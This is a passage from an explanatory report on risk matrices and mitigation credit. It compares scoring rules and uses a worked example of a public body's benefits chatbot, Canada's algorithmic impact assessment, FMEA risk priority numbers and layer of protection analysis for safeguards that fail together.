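All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight had a structure that could rate a rare disaster below more frequent but smaller losses. In the researchers' example, a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, the highest category, while a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, the middle one, even though its expected loss is higher ($12.5 million versus $11.25 million). The review shows that faulty designs were common in published advice, but it doesn't show how often companies fixed the wrong problem as a result.

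The researchers also took a drilling example from one of the industry's own articles and scored it in two ways. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst level the highest number, but five gave it the number 1, so that the smallest product marked the most urgent risk. The drilling matrix has six levels on each scale:

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed cost | Expected loss | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
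|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Counting down instead of up moves the blowout from last place to first, though nothing about the well has changed. This is a version of the relabelling problem from the previous section, and some algebra explains it. Reversing a six-level scale turns a level x into 7 − x, so the new product is

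(7 − x)(7 − y) = 49 − 7(x + y) + xy.

If two risks have the same sum, x + y, only the last term separates them. Counting up ranks the risk with the larger xy, which is the more balanced pair, first, and counting down ranks it second. The well-control problem (3, 5) and the blowout (2, 6) both add up to 8, so they swap places. Adding the levels avoids this, because reversing both scales just reverses the order of the sums.

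Reversing the scales would also change the ranking of the chatbot's risks. If the public body used 1 for the highest rating and 5 for the lowest, a lower product would mean a greater risk. Risk A would still rank first, with a product of 4, but the carers' risk, with 5, would move ahead of risk B, with 8.

Counting down puts the blowout first here, but it isn't the better method in general. The top cost band was "more than $20 million", so the researchers had to assume a figure and chose $50 million. If a blowout cost just over $20 million, its expected loss would be about $1 million, the smallest of the three.

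Thomas and colleagues then returned to ascending scores and changed the width of the probability bands, making each limit a fixed multiple of the one below. The well-control problem ranked first when the multiple was 2.15, but the severe fluid loss ranked first when it was 2.25. Few designers could justify choosing one of these multiples over the other.

### The case for matrices

Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner who helped build software for making risk matrices, accepts most of Cox's points but thinks critics test matrices in isolation. In *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), he argues that matrices, when used skilfully, promote discussion, keep workshops on track and focus managers on the most important risks.

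Talbot thinks the discussion a matrix prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that people need a matrix to have that discussion. Drawing on more than 11,000 reviews of industrial hazards, the consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports that matrices detracted from brainstorming and did not improve a competent team's judgement. This is also weak evidence, because the consultancy is interpreting its own work.

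Ball and Watt (2013) give a stronger reason for doubt in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*. They found that assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure activities, including travel, vastly different ratings, and that the ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. They traced the differences to worldviews and beliefs that people seldom acknowledge. Assessors might discover these differences in a workshop, but the single rating they record doesn't show them.

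A second defence is that matrices only need to sort risks roughly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices for showing senior managers the main risks without overwhelming them with detail. Talbot adds that if a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

This is reasonable if the matrix reliably separates large risks from small ones. Weak consistency is the minimum requirement for that, but a matrix can meet it and still rate large risks as medium. One of Talbot's own examples contains five medium risks with expected losses from $9,000 to $10 million, and a high risk with an expected loss of $90,000. A manager who looked only at the high risks would miss a medium risk more than 100 times as large.

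Matrices work better when likelihood and severity rise together. If the more likely of two risks is always the more severe, any matrix whose ratings never fall as likelihood or severity rises will rank them correctly or tie them. However, the matrix isn't needed in that case to tell which risk is worse.

Talbot's reply to another criticism suggests that this is also uncommon. Thomas and colleagues found six papers with enough data to check whether assessors avoided the ends of the scales. In those papers, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were in the middle levels. On a five-level scale, where levels 2 to 4 count as the middle, an even spread would put 60% of scores there, so only the probability scores suggest a bias toward the middle.

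Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, responds that real risks belong in the middle of the matrix. He argues that organisations either deal with risks that are both likely and severe or don't survive long, and that risks that are neither aren't worth recording. He may well be right, but removing those two corners produced the correlation of −0.5 in the grid above, so the pattern he describes also makes reversals more likely.

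Talbot's most important point is that competent assessors don't use a matrix alone. He recommends precise descriptions of each risk, well-defined levels and a comparison of the costs and benefits of each treatment, using expected monetary value or something similar. Well-defined levels would help, because Thomas and colleagues found that "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once a decade in another. But if an organisation can calculate expected monetary values, it can rank its risks by those values without the matrix.

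Some AI rules also give the matrix a larger role than Talbot does. An Australian rule, for example, lets a system with only low ratings skip the full assessment.

Talbot's advice on combining the levels has also changed. In 2017 he added them and wrote that multiplying would give the same functional results. That is wrong, because a risk rated (5, 1) ranks above one rated (3, 2) when the levels are added (6 to 5) but below it when they are multiplied (5 to 6). By 2023 he thought that multiplying likelihood by consequence makes matrices likely to fail.

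When engineers at a 2013 conference said that risk matrices communicate well, Bratvold replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. The engineers' claim has some experimental support. In the second flood-risk experiment by Sutherland and colleagues, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 14.0 out of 24 across all the questions, and people who read text averaged 12.9. The advantage is small, and the questions tested whether people understood the information they were given, not whether the ratings were right.

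Nobody seems to have shown that matrices improve decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on this in 2008, and Thomas and colleagues later found no published study showing an improvement. Talbot agrees that there is little research on the benefits but points out that many successful organisations use matrices. Many unsuccessful ones presumably do too, so this doesn't show that matrices help. Critics haven't measured how much damage matrices do either, because their evidence is mostly proofs, constructed examples and reviews of designs. A fair test would give similar teams the same risks, let only some of them use a matrix, and compare how much harm their choices prevented.

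Cox advised organisations to use risk matrices with caution and to explain the judgements embedded in them, but he did not call for a ban.

### Weather warnings that forecasters can check

Unlike most users of risk matrices, weather services soon find out what happened. In *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology use this advantage to design a matrix whose ratings forecasters can score against the outcome.

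Their first change is to the severity levels. Many matrices treat moderate, severe and extreme weather as separate outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 9% chance, and the matrix requires no warning for any probability below 10%. The forecaster issues no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. A less threatening forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse, leads to a yellow warning.

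Taggart and Wilke avoid this by nesting the levels, so that they mean "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster rates the likelihood of each level, then issues the highest warning from the resulting cells instead of relying on one cell. In their example for Sydney, the levels start at 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in a day. The first level is rated "likely" because there is a 66% chance of more than 100 millimetres, and the other two are rated "possible". The highest of the three warnings is orange.

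The public body's severity bands have the same weakness. Suppose a fault in the chatbot has a 4% chance of causing a loss in each of levels 3, 4 and 5. Rated separately, each loss gets the lowest likelihood level because its chance is under 5%. But the chance of losing at least £100,000 is 12%, which is one likelihood level higher.

Taggart and Wilke also require that the warning level never fall as likelihood or severity rises. They give the lowest likelihood level no warning at any severity, because otherwise a service would have to warn permanently about every disaster it couldn't rule out. Cox reached the same result for the lowest likelihood level by a different argument. The no-warning rule is more debatable for AI assessments, since a regulator may want to look more closely at every system that could do severe harm.

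The other main change is to base the probability limits on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed event is four times as bad as a false alarm, the limit for issuing a warning is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. In a hypothetical flood service, residents judge a miss and a false alarm equally bad for river levels above 3 metres, which gives a limit of 50%. They judge a miss three times as bad above 4 metres and four times as bad above 6 metres, which gives limits of 25% and 20%.

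These limits also determine the penalties. At the 20% limit, the penalty is 0.2 points for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. If a forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − p) for warning and 0.8 × p for not warning. Warning has the lower expected penalty when p is above 20%, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Exaggerating a risk to be safe, or playing it down to avoid false alarms, makes their expected score worse.

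A forecaster's total score is the sum of the penalties at every limit in the matrix, so lower is better. The service can give more weight to the decisions that matter most. In the Sydney example, 136 millimetres fell. With equal weights, the forecaster who issued the orange warning would score 0.5, and one who had rated all three levels "unlikely" would score 1.8.

This framework is meant to help a service decide when to warn, and it lets the service check how well its forecasters judge likelihood, but it doesn't solve Cox's problem of ranking different hazards by expected loss. The public body could test its own judgments of likelihood for risk A by forecasting each month whether wrong deadlines will cost claimants money, and then checking whether they did. The carers' risk has a 3% chance of happening each year, so the body would wait 33 years on average for a single case. To test those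 forecasts, it would need to pool its results with those of other bodies running similar chatbots.

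## Giving credit for a mitigation

The chatbot's ratings so far leave out the measures that the public body is considering. To get from inherent risk to residual risk, its assessors have to decide how far a measure should lower a rating. They could do this in at least five ways:

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rating | Rate likelihood and severity again, with the measure in place | The levels are fine enough to show the change |
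| Subtraction | Take the mitigation's strength, in levels, away from the inherent level | All steps are equal, and one step of strength cancels one step of risk |
| Percentage | Multiply the inherent score by one minus the mitigation's effectiveness | The score is proportional to the real risk |
| Lookup table | Find the inherent level and the mitigation's strength in a table | A given strength has the same effect on every risk at that level |
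| Threshold deduction | Cut the score by a fixed share once the mitigations earn enough points | Mitigations just short of the threshold are worth nothing, and those beyond it add nothing |

Officials using Australia's impact assessment tool list their measures and then give a residual rating, which amounts to a fresh rating. Teams using the UK's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly choose treatments that bring a risk within their appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to accept), then reassess risks and treatments as the system changes. Canada uses a threshold deduction. None of the three prescribes subtraction, a percentage or a table of control strength. Those rules are more common in general risk assessment, where Krisper lists control among the most frequently used factors, but an AI team can easily build any of them into a spreadsheet.

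Software can make the choice of rule hard to see. *AI Risk Map User Guide* describes a dashboard that calculates an inherent rating for each of 60 AI risks and a residual rating after "all implemented controls". Users can load their own settings, so a manager comparing residual ratings from two organisations would first need to know whether both used the same settings.

### Three rules, three answers

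Suppose an assessor rates a harm's inherent risk as high and the mitigation's strength as medium, and numbers both scales from 1 to 3. Three of the rules then give three different residual risks:

| Rule | Working | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 3 − 2 = 1 | Low |
| Multiplying by the inverted strength | 3 × 2 = 6 out of 9 | High |
| Lookup table | High risk, medium mitigation | Medium |

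Multiplying the ratings roughly approximates the percentage rule when the assessor has no percentage. The assessor has to invert the strength scale, so that a strong mitigation counts as 1, a medium one as 2 and a weak one as 3. Otherwise a better mitigation would raise the score. The possible products are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the organisation might call 1 and 2 low, 3 and 4 medium, and 6 and 9 high.

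The lookup result comes from a table like this one, which is invented but plausible:

| Inherent risk | Weak mitigation | Medium mitigation | Strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

Subtraction fails the relabelling test. If the assessor numbers the strengths 0, 1 and 2, on the reasonable view that a weak mitigation deserves no credit, the same harm scores 3 − 1 = 2, which is medium. The original numbering also gives results below the bottom of the scale, with six of the nine combinations at zero or less, and it lowers a medium risk to low for even a weak mitigation.

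Multiplication has the opposite fault. A low inherent risk with a weak mitigation scores 1 × 3 = 3, which is medium, so adding a weak safeguard to a low-risk system raises its rating. A lookup table avoids such results if its designer checks every cell. In the table above, a mitigation never raises a risk rating or lowers it from high to low. But the table gives the same credit to mitigations that prevent 91% and 99.9% of cases if the assessor rates both as strong.

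Subtracting levels makes sense on a logarithmic scale, for the same reason that adding them does. If each level is ten times the one below, a mitigation that prevents 90% of the expected loss lowers the risk by one level, and one that prevents 99% lowers it by two. A mitigation that prevents 60% lowers it by only 0.4 of a level. So an assessor who subtracts two levels for a "medium" mitigation on such a scale is assuming that it prevents 99% of the loss, which is much more than "medium" suggests.

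### Taking a percentage off the score

The percentage rule looks more rigorous because effectiveness can be a real measurement. The trouble is what the percentage multiplies.

Suppose the public body plans to extend the chatbot to pensioners' benefits. This adds a new risk, C, which isn't among the 600 cases in the body's baseline. The rules for these benefits change every April, and there is a 90% chance that the chatbot misapplies the new rules and tells pensioners they don't qualify. When this happens, 2,000 people lose £2,500 each, or £5 million in all. Risk C is therefore level 5 for likelihood and level 4 for severity, with a score of 20 and an expected loss of £4.5 million a year.

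Staff could run the chatbot on a set of worked cases before each April's update goes live. Suppose this would catch the fault and prevent the whole loss in 60% of the years when the fault arises. The chance of the harm would then fall from 90% to 36%, and the expected loss to £1.8 million.

By the percentage rule, the residual score is 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8. By a fresh rating, a 36% chance is level 3, so the score is 3 × 4 = 12. Here is how each compares with the body's other risks:

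| Risk | Expected loss per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C with the April test | £1.8m | 8 by percentage, 12 by fresh rating |
| B, old rules for a benefit | £500,000 | 8 |
| A, wrong deadlines | £45,000 | 10 |

The percentage rule rates C the same as B and below A, although on average C would still cost claimants 3.6 times as much as B and 40 times as much as A.

Taking 60% off the expected loss is correct, since £4.5 million × 0.4 is £1.8 million, but the score isn't proportional to the expected loss. C started with nine times B's expected loss but only 2.5 times its score, so a 60% cut made their scores equal. Measuring precisely how often the April test works wouldn't fix this, because the body would still be applying that figure to a product of two ranks.

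An organisation that has a percentage reduction for a mitigation usually has, or could estimate, the likelihood and loss it applies to. The organisation would do better to apply the reduction to those figures and then look up the levels, as in the fresh rating.

### What a fresh rating can miss

A fresh rating gets C above both A and B, but it can also go wrong, because it depends on which scale the mitigation affects. Suppose the body drops the April test and instead traces the affected pensioners afterwards and repays 60% of what they lost. The expected loss is the same as with the test:

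| Measure against risk C | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Percentage rule | Fresh rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | £5m | £4.5m | 20 | 20 |
| Test before the update | 36% | £5m | £1.8m | 8 | 12 |
| Trace and repay | 90% | £2m | £1.8m | 8 | 20 |

The severity band for level 4 runs from £1 million to £10 million, so saving pensioners £3 million doesn't change the level. A manager who went by the scores would conclude that tracing and repaying was useless. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes a response plan for when things go wrong as an "important but often overlooked option", because acting quickly can greatly reduce the impact. Teams have another reason to overlook this option when severity bands are too wide to show that reduction.

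The same thing happens on the likelihood scale. These three mitigations each apply to a harm that would cost £5 million:

| Likelihood before and after | Share of cases prevented | Likelihood level | Score | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% to 19% | 10% | 3 to 2 | 12 to 8 | £100,000 |
| 19% to 6% | 68% | 2 to 2 | 8 to 8 | £650,000 |
| 4% to 0.04% | 99% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 4 | £198,000 |

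The least effective mitigation is the only one that earns credit, because it happens to cross the 20% boundary. An organisation that judged its spending by the fall in scores would buy that one and reject the other two. The boundary also gives a team that needs a score of 8 for approval a reason to estimate the likelihood at 19% rather than 21%, and few reviewers could show that the estimate was wrong.

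The unit of exposure can also hide the effect of a mitigation. At one seriously wrong answer in 10,000 conversations, the chatbot gives about ten a year. If a filter stops 60% of them, about four remain, and the chance of at least one in the year is still 98%, so the likelihood level stays at 5. The assessors can credit the filter only through the severity rating, because fewer people lose money. If they don't notice this, they will give it no credit.

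Some measures shouldn't change the rating at all. The toolkit sorts treatments into avoiding a risk, limiting it, transferring it to someone else and accepting it. Its examples of transfer include making users aware of a system's limitations and that they "use the outputs at their own risk". The public body's notice asking claimants to confirm advice with a human adviser is similar. If a claimant ignores the notice and loses £2,500, the body may be less liable, but the claimant is no better off. Since the body's severity scale measures claimants' losses, the notice deserves credit only for the people who go on to check their advice. An assessor using the toolkit's scale for financial loss to the organisation might reasonably give it more credit.

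### Canada's 80% threshold

Canada's federal government requires departments that want to automate administrative decisions to complete an online questionnaire, which awards points for both risks and mitigations without asking officials how strong a mitigation is. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk contribute up to 169 points to the raw impact score, and 41 questions about mitigations are worth up to 77 points.

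If a department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its current score equals its raw score. If it earns 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting percentage puts the system in Level I (up to 25%), Level II (26% to 50%), Level III (51% to 75%) or Level IV (76% and above).

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points to get the deduction. For a system with a raw score of 90, the results are:

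| Mitigation points | Current score | Percentage of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 77 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

A department gets no deduction for a mitigation score of 61 or below, and the full deduction for any score from 62 to 77. A department at 61 therefore has good reason to add one more safeguard, however minor, but once it reaches 62 the score gives it no reason to add another.

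The level determines which safeguards are compulsory. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies), officials at the Secretariat describe two requirements that begin at Level III: a human must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable. The 62nd point could therefore release a department from both requirements.

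In two published assessments, the department got no deduction. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), recorded a raw score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a current score of 52, at Level II. An assessment of a system for managing recalculations of claims, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, has a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. That system was already at Level I, so a deduction could not have lowered its level. In both cases, a reader has to check the mitigation score to tell whether the department had nearly enough safeguards for a deduction or almost none.

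Even a full set of mitigations lowers a system's level only if its raw score is close enough to the boundary below. A system with a raw score of 110, or 65%, drops to 93.5, or 55%, after the deduction and stays at Level III. The deduction can lower the level across about half of the Level IV range, a third of Level III and a seventh of Level II, because it is a percentage of the raw score and so removes more points from riskier systems. This pattern is odd, since the systems most likely to drop a level are those the government classes as having a very high impact.

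The deduction also isn't tied to any particular risk. A department could consult nobody, lose all 10 points for consultation, and still qualify with the 67 points available for other measures. Good privacy practices could then help offset points the system received for its effects on people's health.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigations, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. The same rule is incautious for risks, because a department that doesn't know how its system affects people gets a lower raw score than one that reports a serious effect.

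The Secretariat's documentation gives no reason for either the 80% or the 15%. Its published explanations concern the scoring as a whole. Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer who worked on the tool, described an early version in which each answer would add or remove risk, so that departments could see where their points came from. In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, he called scoring "our greatest challenge" and reported that the team had tried two systems and found neither optimal. Two officials later said in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) that scoring matches the strictness of the requirements to the risk, and that the team sets each question's points by its significance relative to the others. None of these explanations covers why the score should jump at 62 points.

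A plausible defence of the rule is that a high threshold stops departments from offsetting a serious risk one small safeguard at a time, and a 15% cap stops them from moving from Level IV to Level I by documenting mitigations. But a gradual deduction with the same cap would do both without the jump at the threshold. If each mitigation point removed about 0.2% of the raw score, all 77 points would still remove 15%.

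Canada's treatment of the compulsory safeguards is easier to defend. Although the government intends them to reduce the risk, putting them in place doesn't change a system's level. If it did, a department could add the human oversight that Level III requires, have its system moved down to Level II, and then remove the oversight.

### The car industry's risk priority number

Engineers have long used the risk priority number from failure mode and effects analysis to give credit for controls. They calculate it by multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely the cause of a failure is) and detection. As *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) explains, the detection rating depends on how likely the checks in the control plan are to catch the cause.

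A detection rating of 10 means a failure is very hard to detect, so better checks lower the rating. Detection works like the inverted mitigation rating in the multiplication above and has the same defects on a larger scale. The risk priority number falls by 10% when detection improves from 10 to 9 and by half when it improves from 2 to 1, regardless of how many extra failures the new checks catch.

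Quality Digest (2020) gives a pair of failures that shows what can happen:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill the customer, but checks catch most cases | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Minor annoyance, and checks catch few cases | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A team with time to fix only one couldn't use the numbers to choose. Engineers knew about this problem, and the older approach required them to look at any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of its ratings. That protects customers, but it also means that engineers weren't using the product to set priorities in the cases that mattered most.

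The scale itself is uneven. The 1,000 combinations of the three ratings give only 120 different products. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out that no product falls between 901 and 999, and that many people wrongly believe any number from 1 to 1,000 is possible. Even the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which still uses the method for safety checks in radiotherapy, concedes that multiplying and averaging ordinal ratings has no formal justification.

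Krisper objects instead that detecting a hazard doesn't make it less severe. This is true of some checks but not others. If a factory inspector finds a faulty brake and scraps it, no driver is exposed to it. If a warning light comes on after the brake has failed, the driver is already in danger. The public body's weekly staff review is more like the warning light, because staff read conversations that claimants have already had. With a single detection rating, the review could get the same score as a filter that stops a wrong answer before the claimant sees it.

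In 2019, two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in North America and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), replaced the risk priority number in a joint handbook for the car industry. They wrote the handbook partly because suppliers that sold to both German and American carmakers had to rate failures on two different sets of tables, which caused confusion and extra complexity, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Their objections to the number itself, given in presentation slides (AIAG and VDA, 2019), were that it gives each factor equal weight and doesn't distinguish between the combinations that produce a score of 80. There are 21 such combinations, including some with a severity of 1 and some with a severity of 10.

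In the replacement, engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they then look up the combination in a table to find an action priority of high, medium or low. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so good checks can't offset a deadly failure as easily as before. The action priority ranks the need to act on a failure and does not measure how much risk remains. Teams also keep the three original ratings, which multiplying them would have hidden.

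An earlier standard from SAE International, an engineering association, had already played down using a fixed limit on the risk priority number as the main reason for acting. Its revised standard, SAE International (2021), introduced the action priority method. Carmakers including General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen now accept the joint handbook, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*.

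Wide acceptance of the tables doesn't show that they have led to safer cars. They also put 1,000 combinations into three groups, so they produce many more ties than the old number did. Still, an industry with decades of experience and far better failure data than any AI developer gave up multiplying severity by a control rating. AI teams considering that method should probably take this into account.

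### When to call a mitigation strong

All these rules require someone to judge how well the mitigation works, but most don't require that judgment to be checked. The car industry's handbook (VDA QMC) is stricter. Its process includes confirming that an action was effective, and the final report has to assess effectiveness again. An AI team could apply the same standard and lower a rating only after someone has tested the mitigation.

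For risk C, the public body could plant faults in copies of the chatbot, run the April test on each copy and count how many it catches. The number of faults makes a large difference. Suppose the test catches 60% of them:

| Faults caught | 95% confidence interval for effectiveness | Residual likelihood of C | Score by fresh rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 10 | 26% to 88% | 11% to 67% | 8 to 16 |
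| 60 out of 100 | 50% to 70% | 27% to 45% | 12 |

With ten planted faults, the body can't tell whether C belongs at likelihood level 2, 3 or 4. With a hundred, the whole interval falls within level 3. The interval assumes that the planted faults resemble those that would occur in practice, which may be wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Before giving credit for restricting the chatbot to official guidance, the body should ask the chatbot the same questions with the restriction on and off, changing nothing else. It should also report the results separately for groups such as people writing in a second language, because a restriction that removes 80% of errors overall could remove very few of the errors those groups encounter.

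A mitigation can be strong against one risk and weak against another, so it needs more than one strength rating. Suppose each of the chatbot's 100,000 users has one conversation a year, which is about 1,900 a week, and staff review a random sample of 100 each week. If the wrong answers are isolated mistakes, the review covers only about 5% of them. But risk B is a single fault that affects 2,000 people in a year, or 2% of conversations, and the first week's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of those conversations. If staff recognise the fault and the body fixes it within a month, the loss falls from £5 million to roughly £420,000, which lowers B's severity from level 4 to level 3.

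That depends on staff recognising an outdated rule when they read it. Bitar and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective, can make human oversight less effective than it appears. The body can measure this by adding known wrong answers to the weekly sample and counting how many the reviewers flag. For the notice to claimants, it can count how many people contact an adviser after seeing the notice. In the experiments on probability words, people seldom opened a table of definitions that was one click away, so it would be optimistic to assume that most claimants will phone an adviser.

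People who did not build a system are better placed to test it. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests having outside experts try to make the system fail, and giving evaluation to separate teams to counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy (the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks reviewers to check a department's questionnaire answers against its documents and to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, the guide asks them to pause the review until the department has dealt with them. It recommends reviewers from outside the department, and warns against departments reviewing each other's work.

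Only systems at Level II or above need these reviews, so a department's own answers about its safeguards can remove the requirement for anyone to check those answers. For example, a system with a raw score of 49 is at Level II, but 62 mitigation points lower its score to 41.65, or 24.6%, which is Level I. Reviewers also don't have to reproduce a department's test results, so the evidence for even a reviewed safeguard may be the department's own figures.

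If the public body wants to keep words for strength, it could tie them to test results. It might call a mitigation strong against a particular risk only if the lower end of the confidence interval is at least 90%. To qualify in the April test, the mitigation would have had to catch 96 of the 100 planted faults, and it caught 60. The body could also make the label expire. The toolkit notes that treatments can become less effective over time, and advises teams to set alerts for when a system performs differently in use than in testing. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK Government, also includes monitoring how well mitigations work. A new version of the language model or a rewrite of the official guidance would be reason enough to repeat the planted-fault test before anyone relies on the old rating.

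## Giving credit for several mitigations at once

Even after testing each mitigation separately, the public body doesn't know how much they reduce a risk together. Suppose it adds a filter that blocks suspicious answers from the chatbot and a second language model that checks each answer against the official guidance. Thorough tests show that each safeguard alone stops 90% of wrong answers, so the assessors rate both as strong. But the number of wrong answers that reach claimants depends on how many of the filter's misses the second model catches, and neither test measured that.

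Here are two possibilities for 1,000 wrong answers:

| | The checker does equally well on the filter's misses | The checker tends to miss the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Checker stops, out of all 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Checker stops, out of the filter's 100 misses | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that get past both | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |

In the first case, the safeguards are independent. In the second, the checker still stops 900 answers, but the filter also stops 880 of them.

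If a single harm would otherwise be certain to happen during the year, these rates reduce its likelihood to 1% or 8%, which is level 1 or level 2 on the body's scale. If the severity is level 4, the score is 4 or 8. In both cases, the assessors would have entered "strong" twice.

The two 90% figures are compatible with any result from 0% to 10%, depending on whether the checker catches everything the filter misses, none of it, or something in between. Taking 90% off twice assumes that the safeguards fail independently. This assumption matters more as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard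 would.

### How process safety counts layers

Chemical engineers face the same problem when they protect a tank or reactor with several devices. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which AIChE's *LOPA* describes as a simplified technique based on order-of-magnitude estimates. For each pair of cause and consequence, they estimate how often the cause arises and multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed.

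Suppose a compressor fails once in ten years, and three layers of protection stand between that failure and an explosion. If two of the layers each fail one time in 10 and the third fails one time in 100, the explosion happens once in 100,000 years. Engineers can also count in powers of ten, giving each layer one credit for every tenfold reduction in risk. The three layers then get credits of 1, 1 and 2, which Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) note in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* can be added without software. The total of 4 means a reduction by a factor of 10,000.

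The arithmetic is easy because strict rules decide what counts as a layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three conditions:

- **Effective.** The layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. An alarm with nobody to respond to it doesn't qualify.
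- **Independent.** The layer shares nothing with the cause or with any other layer. In the simplest version of the method, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one.
- **Auditable.** Engineers can keep checking that the layer still works as well as they assumed.

According to slides from Purdue University, each layer must also reduce the risk at least tenfold, and training and preventive maintenance don't count as layers. The British guidance also caps some credits. For example, an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

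Bridges and colleagues find that engineers struggle most with deciding where a layer begins and ends. In several companies' studies, pressure relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers accidentally left a second valve on the same pipe closed 1% to 4% of the time, which made the relief valve useless. The committee writing an industry guidebook therefore set the failure rate for this arrangement at 10%, until a site could prove that its workers made the mistake less than 0.5% of the time or installed something more reliable. The failure rate for the chatbot's filter should also count human mistakes. If the filter misses 1% of wrong answers when it is on, but engineers leave it off 5% of the time, it misses about 6% overall.

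Bridges and colleagues hold that engineers can't use LOPA when layers aren't independent. Engineers need a fault tree or an event tree instead. These diagrams trace how failures combine and can include the causes that layers share.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event or condition that disables several safeguards. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* gives three typical sources: shared utilities such as electricity or cooling water, shared components, and a shared location where one fire could destroy everything.

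Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part with a common cause, βλ. If two similar safeguards each fail with probability p, then roughly

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both mitigations, and the second is the chance that they fail at the same time from separate causes.

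Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggested values from 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, β rose from 5% to 12%. Here is what those two values imply for a pair of safeguards:

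| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, β = 5% | Both fail, β = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.13% |

With β at 12%, shared causes double the weaker pair's joint failure rate but multiply the better pair's by 13. Improving each safeguard separately therefore helps less and less unless someone also removes the shared causes.

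The chatbot's 8% corresponds to a β of about 80%, which is far above the values Hauge and colleagues suggested for valves and detectors but may be plausible for two language models.

### Which conditions AI mitigations meet

AI mitigations are often easier to audit than relief valves, because a team can run a filter on thousands of planted errors and log every result.

The filter is a complete layer of protection because it detects a wrong answer and withholds it. The weekly staff review comes too late to stop an individual wrong answer from reaching a claimant. The notice asking claimants to confirm advice detects no errors and leaves all the checking to them. Under the LOPA rules, staff training in the safe use of AI would earn no separate credit.

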